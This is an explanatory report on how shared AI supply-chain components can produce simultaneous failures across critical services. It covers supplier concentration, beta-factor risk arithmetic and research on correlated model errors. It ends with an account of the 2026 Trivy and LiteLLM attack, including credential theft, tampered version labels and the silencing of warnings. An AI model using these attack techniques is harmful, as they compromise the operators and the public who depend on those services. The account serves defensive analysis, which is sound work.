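# How one compromised AI component can affect many critical services at once

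## What an AI supply chain is and how critical services come to share one

An AI supply chain consists of all the parts behind an AI system and the organisations that make, host and update them. These parts, called components, are datasets, trained models, software libraries, development tools, online services and pieces of hardware. A supplier is any organisation or volunteer project that provides a component, directly or through others. Upstream means towards the makers of a component, and downstream means towards the people who use what comes out of it.

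Some of the organisations downstream run services that a country cannot safely lose. The official British term for these is critical national infrastructure, shortened here to "critical services". The definition from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) covers assets, systems, networks and the essential workers who run them, if their loss or compromise could badly damage essential services, national security or the functioning of the state. Security Buyer's *Cyber warfare on critical infrastructure* lists thirteen such sectors in the UK, including energy, water, health, transport, finance, food and government. Private companies own a significant proportion of this infrastructure, according to the UK government's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans* (2017). The organisation that runs a critical service, such as a private water company or a public hospital,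 is its operator. The operator answers to the public for the whole service, including the parts it buys from others.

### Five layers behind one assistant

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the London innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security research centre GCSCC, divides the chain into five layers. To illustrate these layers, suppose a water company gives its maintenance engineers an AI assistant bought from a small software firm. When an engineer asks about a pump alarm, the assistant searches the manuals and old work orders, writes an answer and drafts a repair ticket.

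The bottom layer is hardware, which consists of the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, the servers that hold them, and the firmware, the low-level software inside the machines. It involves a chip designer, a chip manufacturer and a server maker. Sheh and Geappen (2025) point out in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* that there are few alternatives to the chip designer Nvidia, which relies on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan.

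Compute infrastructure is the layer above the hardware. For the assistant, it includes the machines that the software firm rents from a cloud company, along with their storage and login systems. It also includes the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes the firm's software. The water company is not a party to the software firm's contract with the cloud company.

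The AI core, the layer most people mean when they talk about AI, has three parts. Data is the material a developer trains and tests the model on. The algorithm is the training procedure, which covers how the developer adjusts the model after each example and decides when it is good enough. The model is the result, a very large file of numbers used to turn a question into an answer. The software firm uses a large AI developer's base model, a general-purpose model that others adapt or build products on, instead of training its own. That developer relied in turn on the contractors who labelled its data and the many people who wrote the text in it.

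Deployment covers everything needed to run the model in live use, including the program that loads it and handles requests, the access controls, and the monitoring. If the AI developer hosts the model on its own account, the developer does most of this work; otherwise the software firm does. The last layer, integration and user interfaces, includes the chat window, the connectors to the work-order system, the filters on what the assistant may say, and the step at which an engineer approves the ticket. The software firm and the water company's IT staff share the work on this layer.

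So one assistant depends on at least half a dozen organisations, not counting the volunteers who maintain the free software libraries used in almost every layer. The water company has a contract with only one of those organisations. Other schemes divide the chain differently; *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group the Coalition for Secure AI, uses four headings (data, model, application and infrastructure). The choice of scheme matters much less than how little of the chain a buyer can usually see. In the workshop behind the Plexal and GCSCC paper, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, but people who attend a workshop on this subject are probably better informed than most.

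### Four ways of acquiring AI

How much an operator can see and change depends on how it came by the system. There are four main routes.

| Route | What the operator can see | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Build a system in-house | Its own training data, code and test results, but little of what went into the chips, cloud services and libraries underneath | Almost everything above those, including the model itself |
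| Adapt an open model, one whose file anyone may download | The model file and the operator's own additional data; seldom the full original training data | The model's behaviour, through further training; where it runs; when to replace it |
| Call a hosted model over the internet | The requests it sends, the answers it gets and the supplier's documentation | The wording of requests, the filters around the model, the choice of supplier |
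| Buy a product with AI inside | The product's screens, manuals and contract | Settings, and whether to renew |

In practice, these routes combine. The water company bought a product from a firm that calls a hosted model, so the company is two steps away from the model its engineers rely on. Plexal and GCSCC observe that such services simplify adoption by hiding the underlying layers, and that the adopter may then know little or nothing about the data a model relies on or who maintains it. Adopters can change vendors, and 28% of the workshop participants' organisations had done so over trust or compliance problems.

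An organization that buys a product with AI inside is adopting AI, though this is easy to overlook. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, reviewed its systems for its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) and found no reportable AI beyond off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which its staff use to transcribe meetings, sort email and draft documents. Sometimes the buyer makes no decision about AI at all. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet that runs medical records software. A routine update installs a new predictive keyboard that uses AI, and a clinician filling in patient records may not notice at once that the tablet has begun to suggest different words.

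### How AI components differ from ordinary software

Engineers have long worked with software supply chains, and much of what they know also applies to AI. But AI components differ from other software in a few ways that make a shared fault harder to find.

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that a patient programmer can follow from input to output. A model file instead holds weights, the numbers that training produced, and as the Coalition for Secure AI explains, what the model has learned is spread across all of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that an administrator can trace the logic behind an odd database query result step by step, whereas the reasons behind an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Research on explaining models has made progress, but operators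 still learn what a model does mostly by testing it, and no set of tests covers every input.

Data is also a component, because a model, unlike ordinary software, takes its behaviour from its training data, including the errors and biases in it. Sheh and Geappen go further and count as data anything that contributes to the output, including the documents a system looks up and the web pages it opens while it is working. By that definition, an out-of-date pump manual is a faulty component of the water company's assistant, which gives wrong advice even though nobody has changed its code.

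They compare AI supply chains with those for food. A manufacturer of processed food records the supplier and batch number of each ingredient, and the supplier does the same. When someone finds contamination, the supplier can warn every other manufacturer that received the same batch. Comparable tracing for AI is still under development. It may also be harder to do well, since different suppliers' contributions can interact inside a model in ways that are hard to work out from a list of ingredients.

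The supplier of a hosted model can alter or replace it on its own servers, and the operator's next request goes to the new version without any action by the operator. Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version for a while, but the supplier decides for how long. All online software can change this way, but with a model, the operator cannot read what changed. It can only run its tests again, if it knows there was a change.

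### How separate purchases lead to the same suppliers

The water company in the earlier example has two neighbours, a hospital and a bank, that also use AI tools. The hospital's tool came with its patient records system, and the bank's own developers built one for checking loan documents. Each organisation compared the options and chose sensibly, and the three contracts have no supplier in common. But the water company's software firm and the hospital's records supplier both use the same base model, and the bank's tool runs on the cloud that hosts that model. All three development teams also take free libraries from the same package registry, a public online store from which programmers' tools download code. Nobody planned these shared dependencies, and none of the three organisations is in a position to notice them.

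Few companies make base models and many organizations use them, because a model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to offer to one more customer. In a contribution to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, attribute this concentration to high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects. Software libraries spread because they are free and because each may require further libraries that the developer never picked. Build pipelines commonly fetch these libraries from public registries, and Plexal and GCSCC note that updates often start automatically.

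When critical services share an AI component, they risk common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because something they all depend on has failed. In a cascade, by contrast, one system's failure causes another's. How much either risk matters depends first on how widely critical services use AI, and the evidence on that varies by sector.

Hospitals show most clearly how critical services come to share an AI supply chain. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US used predictive AI with their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, which summarises the same research, reports that 80% used models from the company that supplies their records system. Adoption was 90% among customers of the leading records company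 and 50% among other hospitals. Many hospitals, then, chose their AI as a consequence of choosing their records software. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports from a national survey that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their records system in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covers a more recent but much smaller poll by a market-research firm, in which 75% of 120 health systems had at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025.

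In finance, 81% of the firms that answered the Cambridge survey were adopting AI at some level, and 63% ran internal workflows on outside companies' base models. In Britain, the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put adoption at 75%. The 2026 survey of the same name put it at 86%, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Outside suppliers' AI also reaches 53% of the systems that matter most, according to the headline of Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

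The US government counted 3,611 AI projects, or "use cases", across 56 agencies in 2025, up 105% in a year, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings puts the rise at 69%, because its figures imply a 2024 total of about 2,130 rather than the 1,757 used in the official comparison. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the projects, about half. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action. Most agencies did not say who developed their fully deployed projects, but where they did, contractors were involved in 72%.

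Comparable official figures for energy are hard to find, so how far power companies share models with one another, or with anyone else, must largely be inferred from other sectors.

Finance has the best numbers on concentration. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms, AI vendors and regulators around the world which base models they used. Of all respondents, 69% used OpenAI's, 47% used Google's and 32% used Anthropic's. Five providers accounted for more than 80% of the models in use. Among financial firms alone, OpenAI's share was 76%, so two firms picked at random from the sample would both be OpenAI customers about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). This figure doesn't measure the chance that both would fail together, because respondents could name several providers, two customers of one company may use different models, and a firm may use a model only for something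 it could do without. The shares have probably changed since the survey.

Cloud services are at least as concentrated. The top three companies serve more than 80% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey. In Britain, three suppliers hold 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Only 24% of firms said they knew their outside AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about security. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, all reporting on themselves. In the 2024 edition, the top three suppliers' share was 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data, so cloud was the most concentrated of the three in Britain then.

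These shares are measured separately for each layer, but some of the companies operate in more than one. The three big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI models, and some AI firms are active in every layer from chips to applications. A power company that adds a second model supplier as a precaution may still depend on one company's data centres to run both models.

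## How a shared component turns one failure into many

Engineers dealt with common-cause failure long before AI, in plants that install three cooling pumps where one would be enough. If each pump fails independently in one year out of a hundred, all three will fail in the same year about once in a million years. But if the pumps share a power supply, or a maintenance crew fits the same wrong seal to each of them, the two spares add much less protection than this calculation suggests.

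Fleming's beta-factor model estimates how often systems fail together because of a shared cause. It remains the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). In the model, most of a system's failures affect that system alone, but a share, β, comes from a cause that strikes every system in the group at once. If each system fails with probability p in a year, the shared cause strikes with probability βp, and each system also fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p. The systems fail independently when β is 0 and always fail together when β is 1.

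For well-designed backup equipment, β is usually between 1% and 10%, and it is higher where the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Engineers rarely have enough failure records to measure β directly. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies one method for nuclear plants to digital controls. Engineers grade a system from A to E in eight categories and convert the grades into points. The resulting β ranges from 0.1% for a system with the best grade in every category to 30% for one with the worst.

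### Fifty operators and one component

Suppose 50 operators use the same AI component in an important system, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.02, or one a year. A shared cause barely changes that average, as long as each operator's chance of failure stays at 2%.

The shared component changes how failures cluster. If failures are independent, the chance that all 50 operators fail in the same year is 0.02 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 10⁻⁸⁵, which is effectively zero. If β is 0.1, the chance that the shared cause makes all 50 fail together is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years on average. The chance of a year with no failures also rises slightly, from 36% to 40%. An official could therefore learn very little about the risk from decades of good records.

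Now suppose the national response teams can help five operators at a time. With independent failures, more than five operators fail in about 0.05% of years, and when that happens the number is nearly always six, so one operator has to wait. With β at 0.1, the chance of more than five failures rises to 0.23%. The shared cause is responsible for almost nine out of ten of those cases, and in each of these 45 operators have to wait.

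| β | Chance that all 50 fail in a year | Chance that more than five fail | Average number of operators left waiting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.61% | 0.27 |

Raising β from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the last column by more than 160. If anything, the table understates the difference, because it treats all the failures in a year as simultaneous, and six unrelated breakdowns would rarely happen in the same week.

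### Why the harm grows faster than the count

Failures that happen at once cause more lost service than the same number of separate failures, because some operators have to wait for help. Suppose a response team needs a week to restore one operator. Fifty failures spread over 50 years cause 50 operator-weeks of lost service. If all 50 happen at once and the teams can restore five operators at a time, the last five wait ten weeks for service, and the total is 275 operator-weeks. In general, if teams can restore c operators at a time, n simultaneous failures cause n(n/c + 1)/2 operator-weeks of lost service. Once n is well above c, doubling the number of failures roughly quadruples the loss.

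A lost week also does more harm when many operators fail at once. A hospital without its records system can send ambulances to the next hospital, and a water company can borrow engineers and tankers from its neighbour, because the neighbour is normally unaffected. After a shared failure, the neighbours have no capacity to spare, and everyone is calling the same few specialist firms. This happens even without a cascade, such as a power cut that stops the water pumps.

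One advantage of a shared fault is that a single repair may work for everyone. If the fault is in a hosted model, the supplier can fix it centrally and all 50 operators recover together. That doesn't help when each operator has to replace software on its own machines or cancel its own stolen credentials.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists study a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a region that plants only one crop can lose all of it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that relying on the same algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong.

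In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas an independent ranking would have given it a fresh opinion on who was best. Under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm, even though both would hire better people on average if they both kept their human evaluators.

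The proof depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, but a hospital and a water company don't compete in that way. The narrower lesson for critical services is that even if a component is the best choice for each buyer, it may not be best for all of them to buy it.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. Its measure is the observed rate of these total failures divided by the rate expected if errors were independent. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, 1% of applicants should be wrongly refused by both. If the observed rate is 4%, the measure is 4.

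Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether sharing components makes models fail the same people more often. On German credit records and US census data, models trained on the same sample generally had more failures in common than models trained on separate samples. The error rates of the two groups were almost identical, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a base model gave mixed results. In one task on photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared base model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the base model's much broader training kept the finished models from picking up quirks of a small dataset. Developers who left the base model's weights unchanged got more shared failures than those who retrained them. A single value of β therefore probably won't fit every group of systems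 that shares a base model.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk that some people are rejected everywhere, and they caution against settling the question by a quick analogy with farming. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof. Their argument concerns decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so it does little to reduce concern about outages and attacks, where everyone who depends on the failed part loses it at the same time.

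### Whether different models make different mistakes

To reduce this risk, an operator might buy from a supplier that its neighbours don't use. That protects it if their supplier's data centre fails, but it protects against a model's errors only if different models make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without consulting one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, replacing the programmers with AI agents that used models from several companies and three programming languages. In a million random tests of 48 programs, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.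 Many of these joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, which was a shared component even though the programs had different makers.

Diversity still helped when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer. Average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Combining five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%.

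Language models answering questions show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on about 14,000 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 mostly smaller models on a different set of questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Having the same developer added only two to seven percentage points. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

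More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They subtracted each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remaining behaviour. This behaviour was more alike in more capable pairs, and whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. An operator that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore be choosing an unusually similar pair. Ross and colleagues suggest that the causes include overlapping training data and the practice of training every model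 towards the answers that people prefer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the correlation. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar models would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. The annotators were divided on some items, but Kohli found that this kind of difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

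Results from other kinds of task are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

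Lower correlation may not buy much. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both err on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and on at most 5% otherwise. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana applied the formula to 15 open models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the joint errors came from the formula's first term, which depends only on how often each model errs. Changing supplier reduces that half only if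 the new model is more accurate.

The best opposing evidence comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which selects groups of models by a measure of how differently they behave. Voting groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The reduction ranged from about 0.2 wrong answers per 100 questions on school mathematics to 4.3 on a very hard exam. A buyer who wants models that fail independently should probably measure how differently they behave, because the supplier's name is a poor guide to independence.

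### What the beta-factor model leaves out

These correlations describe wrong answers to questions that researchers put to every model at once, so none of them is a β for the 50 operators. An operator needs to know what share of its serious failures would also strike everyone else, and nobody knows that share for AI components. Even in conventional engineering, there is usually plenty of information about how often one part fails but very little about how often several fail together, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out. A β of 0.1 for AI is an illustration, and the true value could be much higher or lower.

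The model also assumes that a shared cause hits every operator or none, but a real fault may reach only those who installed a certain version. The alpha-factor model handles this by giving separate probabilities for exactly one system failing, exactly two, and so on, but it needs even more of the data that nobody has. Correlations between pairs of operators can't replace that data. With β at 0.1, the failures of any two of the 50 operators have a correlation of about 0.1. An event that struck a random 25 of them once in 125 years would produce nearly the same correlation, with each operator's risk still at 2%. An emergency planner therefore couldn't use the correlation to work out whether a shared failure would hit all 50 operators or only 25.

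*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and then shows it in data. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems may be bad questions, since Chen had earlier found and corrected a grading fault that marked some models wrongly. Still, a planner who relied on the pairwise correlations would underestimate the chance that everything fails at once.

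The beta-factor model's most serious omission is that attackers choose their targets. It treats p and β as fixed properties of the equipment, like the rate at which seals wear out. Suppose that breaking into a component costs an attacker £100,000 and that each operator reached is worth £10,000. A component used by one operator would not be worth attacking, but one used by 50 would bring in £500,000 for the same work. Sharing then causes failures that would not otherwise have happened, and p rises along with β. A widely used component may also be better defended, which would lower p. A malicious input may also work against components from different suppliers. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), earlier research found that inputs designed to fool one model also fool others, to the extent that the models share structure.

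### Warnings in finance and the insurers' problem

Financial authorities took up this problem earlier than most, perhaps because they already worry about banks failing together. The International Monetary Fund's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) describes shared dependence on a few providers of cloud services, data or models as the main systemic risk on the operational side of AI in finance. The IMF's concern is that trouble at one provider, whether a technical fault, a cyberattack or a political dispute, could reach many institutions at once. ESRB (2025), a report from advisers to the European Union's financial-risk board, ranks the concentration of AI providers second in importance, after the difficulty of monitoring AI systems.

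Two other IMF publications deal more with attacks on shared software than with faulty models. *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that AI makes it cheaper and faster to find weaknesses in widely used systems, so attackers are more likely to hit many institutions through the same weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, which gives their own views rather than the IMF's, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) add that supervisors have few standard measures of critical dependencies and may not know where the worst concentrations are. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) observes that a firm's own controls cannot remove a dependency that its whole sector shares.

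Insurers have a financial reason to find out where the concentrations are, because one event can cause losses across many policies, which they call accumulation. An insurer that covers all 50 operators for £1 million each would expect to pay out about £1 million a year, whatever the value of β. If failures are independent, it would pay out £6 million or more in a single year about once in 2,000 years. If β is 0.1, it would pay out £50 million in a single year once in 500 years, and it needs enough capital to survive that loss.

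CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, describes such an event as a chain that runs from an attacker and a technique, through a single point of failure, to the impacts and the loss. Losses accumulate at the single point of failure, so a modeller has to know which policyholders depend on it. This work has barely started for AI. Artemis, a catastrophe insurance news site, reports that CyberCube thinks insurers still treat AI as something that makes existing cyber losses larger, and that they will need to model shared computing, cloud and model providers explicitly if AI becomes core infrastructure.

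The methods that insurers use for natural disasters work poorly for AI failures. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarises a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that AI failures, unlike storms, are not limited in place and time. An insurer that covers too many houses in Florida can spread its risk by also covering houses in Norway, but a bank in Oslo and a hospital in Miami may both depend on the same AI model.

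## How a compromised software library spreads

In 2026, attackers twice planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. The companies whose mistakes let the attackers in have since published detailed accounts, which make it possible to trace each attack from the first stolen token.

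LiteLLM saves programmers from writing separate code for every AI supplier. It offers one format for calling more than 100 model services, according to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, an analysis for the security company JFrog. Many teams also run it as a gateway, a server that forwards all of an organisation's model requests and tracks spending. The gateway therefore holds the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI systems, as KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), a German news report, reports. The water company in the earlier example could easily depend on LiteLLM through the small firm that built its assistant, without having heard of it.

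Programmers usually get LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* cites the security company Endor Labs' figure of more than 95 million downloads a month. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 15 to 20 million installations a week, or 65 to 87 million a month. Neither figure counts users, because a build pipeline may download the library again every time it runs. *Three’s a Crowd* (2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, gives a better measure of the library's reach, reporting that LiteLLM was found in 36% of cloud environments. Attackers had used PyPI against AI developers earlier, in December 2022, when test versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch installed a malicious package for about five days because it had the same name as one of PyTorch's own components.

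### From a security scanner to an AI library

The March attack began with a different component, a free program called Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains and which scans software for known weaknesses. Developers often run Trivy in their build pipelines, which may also hold the credentials for publishing the finished software. A malicious version of Trivy could steal those credentials.

In late February 2026, attackers found a mistake in Trivy's project on GitHub, a website where developers store and work on code. An automated process ran code proposed by outsiders and gave it the project's own privileges, which the attackers used to extract a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and changed its credentials, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the team missed some, which still worked. According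 to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, an entry on the vulnerability, the team also did not cancel all the credentials at once. During the few days the change took, the attackers could have used a token that was still valid to steal the new credentials.

On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons that developers use to run Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. Developers often specify an add-on by its version label, which anyone who controls the project can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on one add-on and all seven on the other, so even a pipeline set to use a version from 2021 received the malicious code. They copied the author names, dates and descriptions of the original versions to hide the change. The altered add-on collected credentials before running the genuine scan, so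 developers saw the results they expected.

Aqua Security reports that the Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours. According to the company's list of affected items, however, the malicious Trivy remained available for another hour, and one of the altered add-ons remained available until 05:40 UTC the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attack began. On 22 March, the attackers regained access, released two more malicious versions and published some of Aqua's internal code. The company has found no sign that the attack reached its paid product, which it builds on separate systems. It also adopts new versions of the free scanner in that product only after a delay and a security review.

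LiteLLM's pipeline ran the malicious scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three causes. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it installed the newest one on each run. All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other steps. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored permanently in that environment. The attackers therefore did not need to find a flaw in LiteLLM itself. CloudSEK, another security company, described the sequence to Open Source For You as "one unrevoked token, three tools deep", the tools being Trivy, LiteLLM's build system and the LiteLLM release.

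The malware contained a label naming TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua Security says the label could be a false trail but thinks the attribution is plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

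### The malicious releases of 24 March

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to a timeline from the security firm Integrity360. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, while the malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

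Korolevski and Polkovnychenko report that the malware searched the machine for cryptocurrency wallets and for keys to cloud accounts, servers, databases and code repositories. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. If the machine belonged to a cluster, a group of machines that share their work, the malware tried to install itself on all of them. It also left behind a small program, disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", that checked about every 50 minutes for more software to run. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed that program or made the stolen keys useless.

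InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack. He found it partly by luck, because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed his machine at 11:48 UTC. Trend Micro argues that with better code the attackers would still have been stealing credentials unnoticed. PyPI received 13 reports from users, but the first came about ten minutes after McMahon's discovery, so they don't show that anyone else would have found the malware independently. The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. Integrity360 reports that they flooded the GitHub discussion with automated comments and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it.

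Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat that figure. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives it too, but warns anyone who installed the library up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. By then, the LiteLLM team and PyPI had deleted the files. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload to when it blocked further downloads.

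PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. PyPI runs the registry, and it received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute window would mean that it blocked the package before anyone had reported it. The download count also supports PyPI's figure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the usual 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM together. InfoQ's lower count of just over 40,000 may cover only part of the period.

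The 119,000 downloads were 46% of the roughly 258,000 that LiteLLM would usually get in those 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations took the newest version. The rest were set to install a fixed version, a precaution called pinning. Pinning also protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and the software it needs. Some developers who had not chosen LiteLLM still got the malicious version because another tool, such as a framework for building AI agents, installed it.

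Whether a pipeline installed the malware also depended on when it ran. A pipeline that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, had about an 11% chance of running during the 152 minutes. If all 50 operators in the earlier illustration had such a pipeline, about five of them would have installed the malware on average. A pipeline that fetched the newest version every hour would certainly have installed it.

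An attack can spread from one library to the next by the same method. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing credentials from developers' machines, use them to plant malware in more packages, and then steal credentials from the people who install those. Most people who install LiteLLM don't publish packages that others use, so the attack spreads to other libraries only through the few who do. In the same campaign, the attackers compromised KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx, and the Python package telnyx, whose malicious versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

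### How many organisations the March campaign reached

An organisation is exposed if it could have received a bad component, and compromised if the component did harm there. The figures that security companies published in August 2026 are best read as measures of exposure, although they are based on files that the malware collected.

Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files. It matched 118,829 snapshots of build machines to 2,488 corporate web domains, about 48 per domain on average. CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 files. The two companies probably studied the same collection, because their file counts are so close. If so, their totals don't independently confirm each other.

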